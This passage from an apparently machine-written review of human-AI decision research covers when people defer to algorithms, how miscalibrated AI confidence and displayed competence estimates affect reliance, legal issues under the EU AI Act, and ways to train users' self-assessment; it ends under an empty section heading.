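Even with large gaps and an obvious signal, people did not use the algorithm on about half the hard trials. In the second experiment, summary feedback after each block of trials had no overall effect. But among participants who had practiced only on easy trials, those who got the feedback made fewer requests (15%, compared with 24% without it). Liang and colleagues suspect that these participants used their scores to track their own improvement instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

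The hint had no statistically significant effect on requests, which seems to conflict with the 2007 result for training. But the experiment had only 65 participants, and a rough 95% interval for the hint's effect, averaged over easy and hard trials, runs from a drop of 4 points to a rise of 19. Participants who got the hint also scored above 65% on hard trials in an average of 4.2 of six blocks, compared with 3.3 for those who didn't. Reading one page of instructions is probably a weaker remedy than training, and the group without the hint had also seen the algorithm's score beside their own.

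Some participants said they wanted to compete with the algorithm and saw its advice as a crutch. Others may have hoped to get better with practice. Acting on these motives is an intent error only if accuracy is the sole aim. A trainee radiologist who reads practice scans unaided to build skill has a sensible reason to accept a few more mistakes, though that choice is harder to defend when a patient's treatment depends on the reading.

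### Trust without comparison

The remedies so far assume that people choose by comparing their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested this assumption with 80 students who sorted faulty products from good ones. People working alone would be right about 80% of the time. Half the students worked with a system that was right 90% of the time, and half with one that was right 70% of the time. Some students in each group learned after every decision whether they had been right.

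Students trusted the better system about as much as they trusted themselves, although it was more accurate than they were. Feedback increased their trust in it, their use of it and the accuracy of their joint decisions. But students also used the weaker system, which they should have ignored, and feedback didn't stop them. Students who trusted the system more relied on it more, while self-confidence had no detectable effect.

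Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the machine as a teammate and give it a share of the decisions, regardless of which of them is more accurate. Their study had only 20 students in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect of self-confidence. But if they are right, some users who see 74% for themselves and 65% for the AI will conclude that both should count. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, these users will sometimes choose the answer that is less likely to be correct.

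Wiczorek and Meyer's results for self-confidence conflict with those of Takayanagi and colleagues, whose less confident participants switched to the AI's prediction much more often. One difference is that Takayanagi's group measured confidence in each answer, while Wiczorek and Meyer asked about it once per block of trials. A user's general confidence may be a weak predictor of what they will do in a particular case.

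Long experience doesn't necessarily correct people's view of their own abilities. Workplace Insight's *Accurate feedback doesn’t necessarily dent people’s overconfidence* describes research in which people kept overrating themselves even though their performance data were open and continuous. The researchers suggest that people may notice the results that fit their beliefs and discount the rest. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines feedback on automation whose reliability changes during use. That setting is closer to a side-by-side display, where the AI's chance of being right also changes from case to case.

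### Getting users to act on the figures

Users who doubt a competence estimate need to know where it comes from. "You have judged 31 similar cases and got 19 right" shows them the basis of the estimate and how few cases it rests on, which "61%" alone does not. An estimate built from a simulated user, like the one in the 2023 experiment, is harder to explain this way because the real user never judged the cases behind the percentage. This is a reason to prefer methods that count real past answers, even if they are slightly less accurate.

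Letting users test the figures may persuade them more than an explanation does. Liang's participants sometimes asked for advice on easy trials, where they already knew the answer, and the researchers think they did this to check the algorithm. Practice cases with known answers would let users check a competence estimate in the same way.

Practice is also the time to teach users the decision rule, which is to choose the answer with the higher figure unless they have relevant information that the system lacks. The training should include cases where the rule gives the wrong answer, so that users aren't surprised when it first fails at work. Liang and colleagues found that early mistakes by the algorithm didn't put people off using it later. They attribute this to the instructions, which gave the algorithm's error rate as 30%.

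Feedback during real work should cover many cases at once, because a single failure is almost no evidence of whether the rule is good. It should also focus on disagreements. For example, a monthly summary could show that the user and the AI disagreed 50 times, that the source with the higher figure was right in 37 of those cases, and that the user chose it in 28. Asking users to guess the numbers first would borrow from Sieck and Arkes, whose participants changed their behavior only when they had to answer questions about their own performance.

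Finally, a designer could show the comparison only when the gap between the two figures is large. In the earlier near-tie, with the AI at 70% and the user at 65%, users who follow the display will see it fail in nearly half of their disagreements with the AI and may reasonably conclude that it is useless. With the AI at 85% and the user at 55%, it would fail in only 18% of disagreements. Leaving out the near-ties would therefore let users see the display be right more often, while reducing accuracy only slightly.

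## When the estimate is wrong or discouraging

The more closely users follow the comparison, the more they depend on the competence estimate. If it is too low, they may give up a right answer, and if it is too high, they may keep a wrong one and feel sure of it. An estimate that is right on average can still mislead them in a particular case. Even an accurate estimate can do harm if it is low and discourages the user.

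### What a wrong figure costs

Suppose the user has an 80% chance of being right and the AI has a 70% chance, but the display shows 60% for the user. By the earlier disagreement formula, the user is right in about 63% of their disagreements with the AI. A user who believes the display and takes the AI's answer is right in only 37% of them. If the user's true chance is 72%, switching to the AI's answer lowers the chance of being right in a disagreement only from about 52% to 48%.

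| User's true chance | Shown for the user | AI's chance | User right in disagreements | AI right in disagreements | Right answers lost per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 70% | 63% | 37% | 10 |
| 72% | 60% | 70% | 52% | 48% | 2 |
| 68% | 80% | 70% | 48% | 52% | 2 |
| 60% | 80% | 70% | 39% | 61% | 10 |

A wrong choice between the user's answer and the AI's lowers the chance of being correct by the true gap between them. Showing 69% to the user whose true chance is 80% would therefore do as much harm as showing 60%, if both lead the user to wrongly choose the AI's answer. A designer with limited time should look for the kinds of cases where users are much better or much worse than the AI, and check the estimate there first.

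The last column assumes that the user follows the display. A user who ignores it is unaffected by whether it is right or wrong.

An estimate that is too high also does harm when the user and the AI agree. Suppose the display puts the user's chance of being right at 80% and the AI's at 70%. If their errors are independent, they would be right in 90% of the cases where they agree. If the user's true chance is only 60%, that figure falls to 78%. A doctor who would order another test at 78% but not at 90% would therefore skip it, even though the display didn't change whose answer they used. Ma and colleagues similarly warn that physicians could become falsely confident in a diagnosis if the system overestimates their ability.

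As a partial remedy, they also suggest using their model of the user to identify cases where the user and the AI will probably agree but neither is likely to be right. The system could then encourage the user to think again, whereas an ordinary display would confirm the shared answer.

Even when the estimates are accurate, users will sometimes be wrong to follow them. If the user has an 80% chance of being correct and the AI has a 70% chance, the user is right to keep their own answer when the two disagree, but will still be wrong in 37% of those disagreements. A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is off. Over 20 disagreements, the user should be wrong about seven times if the 80% is accurate and about 12 times if the true figure is 60%, so that many cases will usually be enough to detect an error of that size.

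### How people respond to miscalibrated AI confidence

No published experiment appears to have shown people deliberately wrong estimates of their own competence beside AI confidence. The closest evidence comes from studies that distorted the AI's confidence figure.

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that a ten-point error in an AI's average confidence was enough to make collaboration worse. They asked 126 people which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

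| AI's average confidence | Gain in accuracy from the advice | Wrong advice misused | Right advice rejected | Participants who noticed the miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 points | | 83% | 29% |
| 70% (accurate) | 11.9 points | 28% | 73% | |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 points | 41% | | 26% |

A ten-point error in either direction removed at least 39% of the benefit of having the AI, and most participants thought the confidence figures were appropriate.

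In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants during practice whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and showed them after each answer whether it was right. About three quarters now recognized the miscalibration. But participants also trusted the AI's answers less, though these were as good as before, and those with the overconfident AI rejected more of its correct advice. Overall, participants' decisions did not improve significantly. Correcting a figure is therefore better than adding a note that it may be too low.

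Fregosi and colleagues studied what happens when an AI's confidence is misleading on a particular case. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles with five options each, then saw a simulated AI's answer with its confidence labeled high, medium or low. The AI was right on half the puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone solved about 26% of them.

Seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where the AI was either confident and right or unsure and wrong. Accuracy rose by only 2 points on the seven where it was confident and wrong or unsure and right. The other five puzzles had a medium confidence label.

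The researchers call the seven mismatched cases "miscalibrated", but a perfectly calibrated AI also produces cases like these, because one in five of its answers at 80% confidence will be wrong. Some gap between the two sets was inevitable, since anyone who pays attention to the labels will do better when they match the truth, but the size of the gap is more informative. Misleading labels wiped out nearly all the benefit of an AI that was about twice as accurate as its users. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, though, so differences in difficulty may account for part of the gap.

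Unwarranted doubt was especially harmful. Participants who had started with a wrong answer rejected the AI's right answer 0.53 times as often as they accepted it when the AI was confident, and 5.96 times as often when it was unsure. A competence estimate that is too high could have a similar effect, because it also gives users a reason to reject right advice.

### Learning to correct a biased figure

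People can learn to adjust for a biased confidence signal if the conditions are good enough. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 participants a one-second animation of colored dots, then an AI's judgment of which color had the most dots and its confidence in that judgment. Participants said whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue.

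| AI's confidence | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Within 50 trials, participants judged the overconfident and underconfident AIs as accurately as the standard one. Reversed confidence was much harder, and 44% of that group never learned to use it. Li and Steyvers explain the difference with a model in which people adjust both their general trust in the AI and how strongly they respond to changes in its confidence after each mistake. When the AI's confidence is always too high, people mainly need to change their general trust, but when it is reversed, they have to abandon the assumption that higher confidence means a better answer.

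Real users are unlikely to learn this quickly. The AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones so cleanly that an ideal observer would have scored 97%. Participants also got feedback within moments and had no opinion of their own to rely on instead. Participants in the photograph experiment did have their own opinions, which probably explains why those who recognized the miscalibration rejected the AI's advice when they could have corrected for its bias.

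### What carries over to a figure about oneself

Some of this evidence should apply to competence estimates. Users can't easily tell from a percentage alone whether it is ten points off. A constant bias is easier to correct than one that varies by case, and warnings can make people reject good information along with the bad.

Comparing the user's estimated chance of being correct with the AI's depends on the difference between the two figures, so errors can cancel out or add up. If both estimates are ten points too high, the source more likely to be correct still has the higher figure. But if the user's true chance is 80% and the AI's is 70%, underestimating the user and overestimating the AI by just over five points each reverses the order. Checking only that each estimate is within ten points of the true chance would miss this error.

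Users also start with a view of their own ability, but not of an unfamiliar AI's. That view could help them spot a bad estimate, but it could equally make them dismiss a good one, as some of the participants who doubted the figures in 2023 may have done.

Learning to correct the estimate is also harder. Li and Steyvers' participants could see each time whether the AI had been right. To check a competence estimate the same way, users need to know whether their unaided answer would have been right, and they may never form one if the AI's advice is on screen from the start.

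Self-confidence is an unstable check on the estimate because it drifts toward the confidence an AI displays. In *As Confidence Aligns*, 270 people judged incomes in three rounds of 40 cases. They worked alone in the first and third rounds and saw an AI's answers and confidence in the second. The AI's confidence averaged about 80%. Participants' average self-confidence moved about 0.4 standard deviations closer to that level in the second round, and in the third it was still about 0.3 standard deviations closer than in the first. The drift was similar whether participants made the final decision or only watched the AI decide.

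Participants' own accuracy stayed at about 64%. Most were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward its figure made their calibration worse. More accurate participants were slightly more confident in the first round (a correlation of 0.17), but that link had disappeared by the second. Feedback after each answer reduced this shift, and participants who received it were no longer significantly closer to the AI's confidence in the third round than in the first.

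Every group in this experiment saw the AI, so practice may have caused part of the change. But practice alone doesn't easily explain why some participants who started out more confident than the AI became less confident.

The drift is a reason to show the two estimates side by side. If an AI gauge at 80% raises users' confidence, an accurate figure of 64% for themselves might lower it again. The study's researchers suggest giving people information about their own abilities for this reason, but nobody seems to have tested whether a second gauge has this effect. The drift is also a problem for any system that estimates users' competence from their reported confidence. A correction fitted before users saw the AI could be wrong after they have worked with it for a few weeks.

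### When a low figure is accurate

Seeing an estimate of their own likely correctness might change how accurate people are, whereas displaying the AI's confidence doesn't change the AI's accuracy. Someone who sees a low estimate could try harder, give up or carry on as before.

The display is meant to help users defer to the AI when it is more likely to be right, so feeling discouraged about one such case does little harm. The harm comes when users also lose confidence in cases where they are more likely to be right. In the earlier 100-case example, a user who always followed the higher figure got 79.5 right answers, while one who always followed the AI got 76.5. A user who sees a run of low figures and starts always deferring to the AI loses those three answers. If they also put less effort into their unaided answers, they will be right less often, and their next estimate will accurately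 reflect that.

The figures may also feel worse than they are. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) applied a standard behavioral economics formula for how people weigh probabilities when facing gains and losses. With their setting for Americans, the formula gives a stated 80% the weight of about 68%, and a stated 60% the weight of about 53%, barely better than a coin toss. The formula preserves the order of probabilities, so it shouldn't change which gauge looks higher if users read both the same way.

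In experiments on rain forecasts and loan approvals, calibrating the AI's probabilities was not enough to bring people's decisions into line with them. Adjusting the calibrated probabilities for how people distort them significantly strengthened the link between the probabilities and the decisions, although participants didn't report trusting the system more. Nobody has fitted the adjustment formula to estimates of people's own ability, where pride might matter more than money.

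The effects of feedback on performance vary widely. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 results from 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to lift a typical person above about 66% of those who received none. But performance fell in more than a third of the results, and chance variation between studies could not explain these declines.

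Kluger and DeNisi found no evidence that feedback about failure and feedback about success differed in their average effects. They proposed that feedback works less well the more it shifts attention from the task to the self. If they are right, "people often misjudge self-employed workers like this one" is safer to show than "you have a 58% chance of being right", even when both are based on the same data. However, they analyzed feedback on work people had already done, whereas a competence estimate is a forecast shown before the answer.

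Experiments with false feedback can separate the effect of a low figure from the effect of low ability, because the researchers assign the feedback at random. Lane, Daugherty and Nyman (1998), in *Feedback on ability in counseling, self-efficacy, and persistence on task*, gave 29 students negative feedback on their ability as counselors and 16 students positive feedback. The negative group reported lower self-efficacy, meaning belief in their ability to do the task, but persistence didn't depend on the feedback. With only 45 students, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Performance has fallen in some other false-feedback experiments but not in all of them.

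People's beliefs about ability may explain some of this variation. In the first experiment of *Self-Doubt Effects Depend on Beliefs about Ability*, the researchers led some participants to think of ability as fixed and others as something that can grow. Among those who thought it was fixed, people with more self-doubt were more nervous and did worse at solving anagrams. Self-doubt had no significant effect in the other group. A display that presents 58% as a current estimate, and shows how it has changed with practice, should therefore be less discouraging than one that presents it as a fact about the user.

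### Warnings to students

Universities have come closer to showing a competence estimate by telling students what a model predicts about their results. *Effects of Early Warning Emails on Student Performance* (2021) examined a large introductory course in mathematical statistics. Software estimated each student's chance of passing the final exam from their work on an online platform, and the teachers emailed a warning to students whose chance fell below a cutoff. The researchers compared students just below the cutoff with those just above it, who should have been similar in other respects.

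The estimated effect was positive but imprecise, so the study found no sign that the warnings discouraged students on average, but it can't rule out a small harm. The researchers think a single email is a weak signal for students who already get other feedback. A correctness estimate shown on every case is a much more persistent signal.

Averages can also hide bad outcomes for a few people. EdSurge's *When a Nudge Feels Like a Shove* (2018) reports a story from Mark Milliron, a co-founder of the education technology company Civitas Learning. A working mother fell behind during a month when her children had the flu and she had a big project at work. She said she left school because of the early-warning messages she received. This is a single secondhand account, and she might have left anyway. But the model detected that she was behind and not that the cause was temporary, and a competence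 estimate based on a user's worst month would have the same flaw.

Some evidence also suggests that a low figure makes people more careful. In the 2023 experiment, twice as many participants reported reconsidering their answers because of the figures as reported losing confidence because of low estimates. One wrote that it had helped to see a score "not as high as I thought." In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a bar chart comparing users' performance with the AI's produced an improvement of borderline significance. Some users said the chart had helped them reflect, but one said it had given them "visual 'faith' in the AI", which may be a problem if the AI is wrong.

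On this evidence, an occasional low figure is unlikely to discourage most users. The risk is probably greatest for people who see low figures day after day and cannot improve them, but no study of the display has lasted long enough to observe this. A designer could test it by withholding the figure from a random half of users for a few months, then comparing the two groups' effort, unaided accuracy and willingness to overrule the AI when they should. Rotondi, Rudoler and colleagues (2023) used a similar design for predicted grades in *Using a Midterm Warning System to Improve Student Performance and Engagement*, emailing them to a randomly chosen 178 of 358 statistics students.

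### Errors that fall on some users more than others

An estimate that is calibrated overall can still harm one group of users more than another. In the earlier example, the gauge shows everyone 70%, although experienced staff are right 80% of the time and new staff 60%. If the AI's chance of being right is 75%, everyone sees a higher number for the AI than for themselves, and experienced staff who defer to it lose five right answers per hundred cases. If the AI's chance is 65%, everyone sees a higher number for themselves, and new staff who trust their own judgment lose five. Replacing the AI with a better one can therefore shift the harm from new staff to experienced staff, even if the competence estimate stays the same.

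Another problem is that adjusting individual scores toward a group average can give people with identical records different estimates. In the earlier calculation, a user who got 17 of 20 cases right received an estimate of 75%, because the group averaged 70%. If the system instead split users into separate groups and this user's group averaged 60%, the same record would give an estimate of about 68%. If the AI's confidence were 72%, the comparison would suggest that a user with the 75% estimate should trust their own judgment and a user with the 68% estimate should defer to the AI.

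If the difference between the groups is real, this adjustment makes the estimates more accurate on average. But at the same success rate, the person in the lower-scoring group needs 60 answers to reach the 75% estimate that the other person reaches after 20. Grouping people by training or experience on the task is easier to defend than grouping them by sex, age or ethnicity, which may also break discrimination law. The designer can limit the unfairness by giving the group average less weight, but this makes everyone's estimates noisier.

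A low estimate can also hurt some people more than others, even when it is equally accurate for all of them. Someone who already suspects they don't belong in a job may take an estimate of 58% as confirmation, while a confident colleague may dismiss it. Checking calibration by group won't detect this, so the designer also needs to compare how groups behave after seeing low estimates.

### When the employer can see the figure

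A system that estimates how often each user is right also produces a record of their performance. An employer might want to use that record to assign cases, set pay or decide whom to dismiss.

Small samples make the estimates unsuitable for ranking people. If two workers are each right 70% of the time, their scores on a 20-case test will still differ by 15 percentage points or more in almost 40% of comparisons. The scores also depend on which cases a worker gets, so the person who handles the hardest ones may look the weakest. The competence estimate describes unaided answers, but an employer should care more about final decisions. A worker with modest unaided accuracy who knows when to use the AI can be more valuable than a more accurate worker who never uses it.

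Using the estimate to judge staff would also make it less accurate. Workers who know that their unaided answers count toward a review have a reason to take unusual care or look up the answers. The estimate would then be too high for ordinary work, and showing it would encourage them to overrule the AI too often.

Recording the user's estimated chance of being correct beside the AI's confidence could push people to follow the AI even when they have good reason not to. Suppose a loan officer has relevant information that the AI lacks, but the AI has the higher figure. If the officer overrules the AI and is wrong, a manager can use the recorded figures to blame the officer. The officer can use the same figures to excuse a mistake made by following the AI. The officer therefore has a reason to ignore the information, even though such information justifies leaving the decision to a person.

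In the European Union, using the estimate to assess staff would make the system "high-risk" under the AI Act, the category with the strictest rules for permitted uses. Annex III of the Act includes in this category AI systems intended to inform decisions about promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to people's behavior or traits, or monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A system that gives managers each employee's estimated accuracy fits this description.

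The classification is less certain for a display that only the employee can see. It depends on the system's intended purpose, and a provider could say the purpose is to support the employee's decisions. A regulator might answer that estimating an employee's accuracy on every case evaluates their performance, whoever sees the result. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people. EU data protection law counts predicting someone's performance at work as profiling, so a provider whose display falls within the category would struggle to use the exemption.

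An employer that ranks staff with a display meant only for users can become legally responsible as its provider. Employers also have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them for this category until December 2, 2027.

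## Teaching people to judge their own accuracy instead

Many of these problems arise because the system estimates each user's accuracy, and the user may distrust that estimate or an employer may misuse it. The main alternative is to train users to estimate their own accuracy. Users with accurate self-confidence can compare it with the AI's confidence and choose between the two answers themselves, so the system doesn't need to model them or display a second estimate. However, users usually need to practice on cases with known answers to learn how often they are right when they feel sure.

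### What poor self-judgment costs

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared how well people and an AI decide which cases to hand to each other. Online workers chose one of ten categories for each of 100 photographs. Some worked alone, while others could hand any photograph to the AI without seeing its answer. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the AI had delegated instead. In this calculation, the AI kept a photograph if it was at least 71.7% confident, the average accuracy of people working alone, and otherwise used a person's answer.

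| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI delegating to people | 87.0% |
| Always using a right answer if either had one | 89.9% |

Letting people delegate to the AI didn't significantly improve their accuracy, and they still did worse than the AI alone. When the AI delegated to people instead, its accuracy rose by ten points, and it did better than it had alone when paired with all but three of 146 people. It decided when to delegate through a simple comparison of its own likely correctness with the person's, using an average instead of an estimate of each person's competence.

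In a second experiment, 453 people also rated how certain they were about each photograph, from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to keep only the photographs they rated 4 and hand the rest to the AI. For another group, the system applied this rule automatically. The share of photographs handed to the AI rose from 13% to about 34% in both groups, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with advice and 77.5% with the automatic rule, about the same as the AI alone.

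Fügener and colleagues blame a lack of "metaknowledge", people's ability to tell what they know from what they don't. Average certainty rose with average accuracy on photographs that at least 70% of people got right, but the two were unrelated on harder photographs.

People's certainty ratings were still informative overall. Without the rule, they were right on 43% of the photographs they kept at certainty 1, 52% at certainty 2, 68% at certainty 3 and 87% at certainty 4. Part of the problem may have been that people and the AI struggled with the same photographs, and better self-judgment wouldn't have prevented those shared errors. If the 87% also held under the automatic rule, the AI was right on only about 59% of the photographs it received. That estimate is too low if, as the researchers suspect, some people overstated their certainty to avoid delegating.

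Showing people the right answers may not improve their self-judgment either. In a later experiment with 289 people, half saw their own answer, the AI's and the right one after every photograph. They delegated 12.4% of photographs, compared with 12.0% in the group without feedback, and on the harder photographs their certainty tracked difficulty no better than the other group's. Accuracy was only about 54% in both groups, far below that in the earlier experiments, so many participants may not have been trying hard enough to learn from feedback.

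### Three ways to improve self-confidence

In 2024, Ma and colleagues ran three experiments on self-confidence, again using income judgments. The first measured people's calibration error, the average gap between their stated confidence and actual accuracy, without trying to reduce it. Ninety-four people gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. People with larger calibration errors tended to have higher under-reliance on the AI (a correlation of 0.404) and higher over-reliance (0.343).

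This fits the idea that poor self-judgment leads to bad reliance, but differences in skill could produce the same correlations. Both reliance measures count wrong final answers, so people who are worse at judging incomes tend to score badly on both. They will also have larger calibration errors if they feel as confident as everyone else.

Calibration error is also hard to measure from 20 answers. If a perfectly calibrated person gave four answers at each of five confidence levels (55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%), chance alone would still produce an average gap of about 16 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

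In the second experiment, 241 people judged incomes without AI. A control group worked as usual, and three groups each used a different method meant to help them judge their own accuracy.

| Method | What people did | Accuracy compared with control | Calibration error compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing the opposite | Before rating their confidence, named features that favored the other answer and the likeliest reason they could be wrong | Higher | Lower |
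| Betting | Staked up to ten coins on each answer, then rated their confidence | Higher | No significant difference |
| Calibration feedback | Did 20 extra practice cases with feedback, then worked without it | Higher | Lower |

After each practice case, people in the feedback group learned the right answer and whether their confidence had been too high, too low or about right. After all the practice cases, they saw their overall accuracy beside their average confidence, and a chart of how often they had been right at each of five confidence levels.

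Arguing the opposite also improved calibration, but people found it more complex and mentally demanding than the other methods. It doesn't require known answers, so it may suit rare, important decisions for which no practice cases exist. Ma and colleagues chose feedback for their final experiment because it worked without making the task less pleasant.

They suggest that betting failed because people didn't care enough about losing coins. The payoffs may also have contributed. People won or lost whatever they staked, so anyone with more than a 50% chance of being right would earn the most on average by staking all ten coins. That bet earns an average of one coin at a 55% chance and nine at 95%. The payoffs therefore gave people no reason to distinguish a weak hunch from near certainty. A better game would deduct points in proportion to the squared gap between the stated probability and the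 outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. People would then do best on average by stating their true chance of being right.

The control group was the worst calibrated, but people in it thought their self-confidence was more appropriate than people in the feedback and arguing-the-opposite groups did. Asking users whether they need training is therefore a poor way to decide who gets it.

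### Better reliance or better first answers?

The third experiment tested whether calibration feedback improves decisions made with AI. Of 117 people, 57 did the practice session with feedback and 60 saw only a demonstration of the task. Everyone then judged 20 incomes, giving a first answer and their confidence before seeing the AI's answer and confidence. The AI was right in 75% of cases.

The trained group had lower calibration error, lower under-reliance and higher final accuracy. Over-reliance did not differ significantly, but the experiment included only five cases of wrong advice, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

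But before seeing the AI's advice, the trained group was already right 78% of the time, significantly more often than the untrained group and slightly more often than the AI. Its final answers were not significantly more accurate than its first ones. Twenty practice cases with the right answers can teach people to judge incomes better, as well as to judge their own accuracy.

Better first answers also lower under-reliance, even if people respond to advice the same way. Suppose the AI is right on 15 cases and an untrained user first gets four of them wrong. If the user switches to the AI's answer in one of those four, three answers stay wrong, and under-reliance is 3 of 15, or 20%. A trained user who first gets three wrong and switches at the same rate averages 2.25 wrong final answers, or 15%.

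Accuracy on cases where a person's first answer and the AI's disagreed is a more direct measure of how well people choose between the two. The groups did not differ significantly in this accuracy or in how often people switched answers. The trained group more often ended up with the answer of whichever party was more confident, which Ma and colleagues see as more rational use of the confidence figures. But this measure can rise even if people make the same choices. A user who reports 60% confidence and keeps their answer when the AI is at 70% counts as ignoring the higher figure. If the same user reports 75% and keeps the same answer, they count as following it.

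The experiment could have separated the two explanations by adding a third group that practiced on the same 20 cases and saw the right answers, but received no information about its confidence. Without that group, the experiment shows that the practice session as a whole improved accuracy, but not that better self-judgment was responsible.

Following the more confident party also has a predictable drawback. The trained group made fewer errors than the untrained group when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but more when the AI was unsure and right or confident and wrong. The researchers' selection method would put 13 of the 20 cases in the first category and seven in the second. In the 2023 experiment, the side-by-side display helped most when the AI was confident and wrong, so training and the display may help on different cases. However, the display's benefit came from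 only two cases, and the AI was unsure but right in six of the training study's seven second-category cases.

### People who underrate themselves

Training that makes overconfident people more cautious could make cautious people too bold. *Knowing About Knowing* tested this with 249 people, who answered multiple-choice logic questions and could change each answer after seeing an AI's. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right. About half then took a four-question tutorial that gave the right answers and explained their mistakes, while the rest answered the same four questions without feedback. Everyone then answered six more. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six.

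On the first six questions, people who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of the cases where they disagreed with it, compared with 53% for people who estimated their score correctly. The table shows how people who misjudged their scores did before and after the tutorial.

| | Overestimated their score (50 people) | Underestimated their score (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
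| Accuracy when they and the AI first disagreed | 27% → 41% | 68% → 44% |
| Switching to the AI when they disagreed | 31% → 36% | 47% → 48% |

The researchers conclude that the tutorial helped people who had overrated themselves, although the improvement did not meet their strict threshold for significance. They suggest that the tutorial gave people who had underrated themselves the illusion that they were better than the AI.

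Chance could produce much of the same pattern. A score on six questions depends heavily on luck, and people who underestimate their score have often just been lucky. Their accuracy should fall toward the average on the next six questions, with or without a tutorial. It fell to 55%, close to the 57% average for all participants over both sets. If these people had come to feel superior to the AI, they should have switched to its answers less often, but their switching rate hardly changed.

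The apparent improvement in self-assessment has the same problem. Among the 87 people in the table, the average gap between estimated and actual scores fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But the table excludes the 37 tutorial participants who had estimated their first score exactly. With them included, the average gap on the first six questions was about 1.17, so the tutorial may not have improved anyone's self-assessment.

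The fairest test compares everyone who was randomly assigned the tutorial with everyone who wasn't. On the last six questions, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. The researchers suggest that opposite effects on overconfident and underconfident people could have canceled out, but the tutorial may also have done very little. The risk to cautious users is still plausible, so a designer should compare trained and untrained users among those who start out underconfident.

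### Learning about oneself from the AI's reasoning

Von Zahn and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, found a way to improve self-assessment without telling people whether they were right. In their first experiment, 149 German real estate agents predicted the listing prices of four apartments and could delegate any of these predictions to an AI. Before starting, half the agents saw charts of how each apartment feature, such as size, affected the AI's predictions.

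A prediction counted as right if it was within 10% of the listing price. Agents without the charts expected to be right 54% of the time but were right only 11% of the time. Those who saw the charts expected 44% and were right 14% of the time. The average gap between expectation and performance fell from 43 to 29 percentage points, mostly because the agents became less confident.

Agents who saw the charts also delegated more of the apartments to the AI (54% instead of 41%), and the average error in the final predictions fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. They seem to have chosen better which apartments to predict themselves, because their errors on those were smaller too. But the AI alone had an average error of about €114,000, so delegating every apartment would have reduced the error further.

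In a second experiment, 152 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers had repaid their loans. Those who saw explanations of the AI's general approach delegated 59% of loans to the AI, compared with 54% without the explanations, and the share of correct final predictions rose from 63% to 66%. The researchers also measured confidence on each loan, which shows whether people could tell easy cases from hard ones.

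| | Loans people usually judge correctly | Other loans |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people working alone in an earlier test | 80.5% | 46.2% |
| Average confidence without explanations | 69.8% | 67.5% |
| Average confidence with explanations | 66.2% | 61.0% |

The explanations widened the difference in confidence between the two kinds of loans from 2.3 to 5.2 points, which is an improvement but still far less than the 34-point difference in accuracy. People were already too cautious about the loans they judged well, and the explanations made them even more cautious.

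Confidence fell mainly among people who thought the AI's approach differed from their own. Seeing a different approach may have made them notice things they had overlooked. This helps when the AI has learned a real pattern, but von Zahn and colleagues warn that explanations based on spurious patterns could mislead people about their own ability.

### Knowing which cases to trust oneself on

A user who is right 70% of the time can become calibrated by reporting 70% confidence in every answer, but this doesn't show which answers are more likely to be right. To do better, users have to learn to tell which answers they are likely to get right and which they are likely to get wrong.

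The 2024 training experiments provide little evidence that people learned to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Besides calibration error, Ma and colleagues measured how often people were confident but wrong and how often they were unsure but right. Both should become rarer as this skill improves, but feedback did not significantly reduce either one, whether in the experiment with AI or the one without it.

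Spitzer and Holstein found that people's sense of which cases suit them can mislead them. Participants adjusted their self-ratings from one income case to the next, typically by about 12 points. When they rated themselves higher on a case than they did in general, they were more likely to keep it, and the final answer was less likely to be right.

Because people's ratings on each case stayed so close to their general view of themselves, Spitzer and Holstein recommend working on that view before the task starts. That could correct someone who is overconfident in general, but it wouldn't teach them which cases they misjudge. To learn that, they would need separate feedback for each kind of case, such as being told that they are right about 85% of office workers but only 55% of self-employed people.

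People judge their own accuracy better on some tasks than on others. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) scored people's answers for completeness. People who felt more confident beforehand gave more complete answers, and AI advice made answers more complete without significantly changing that link. Confidence afterward was not significantly related to completeness. The link with earlier confidence doesn't show that someone who felt 80% confident would have an 80% chance of success. But it is a reason to measure users' self-confidence before paying for training, since some may already judge themselves well enough.

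### Training compared with a side-by-side display

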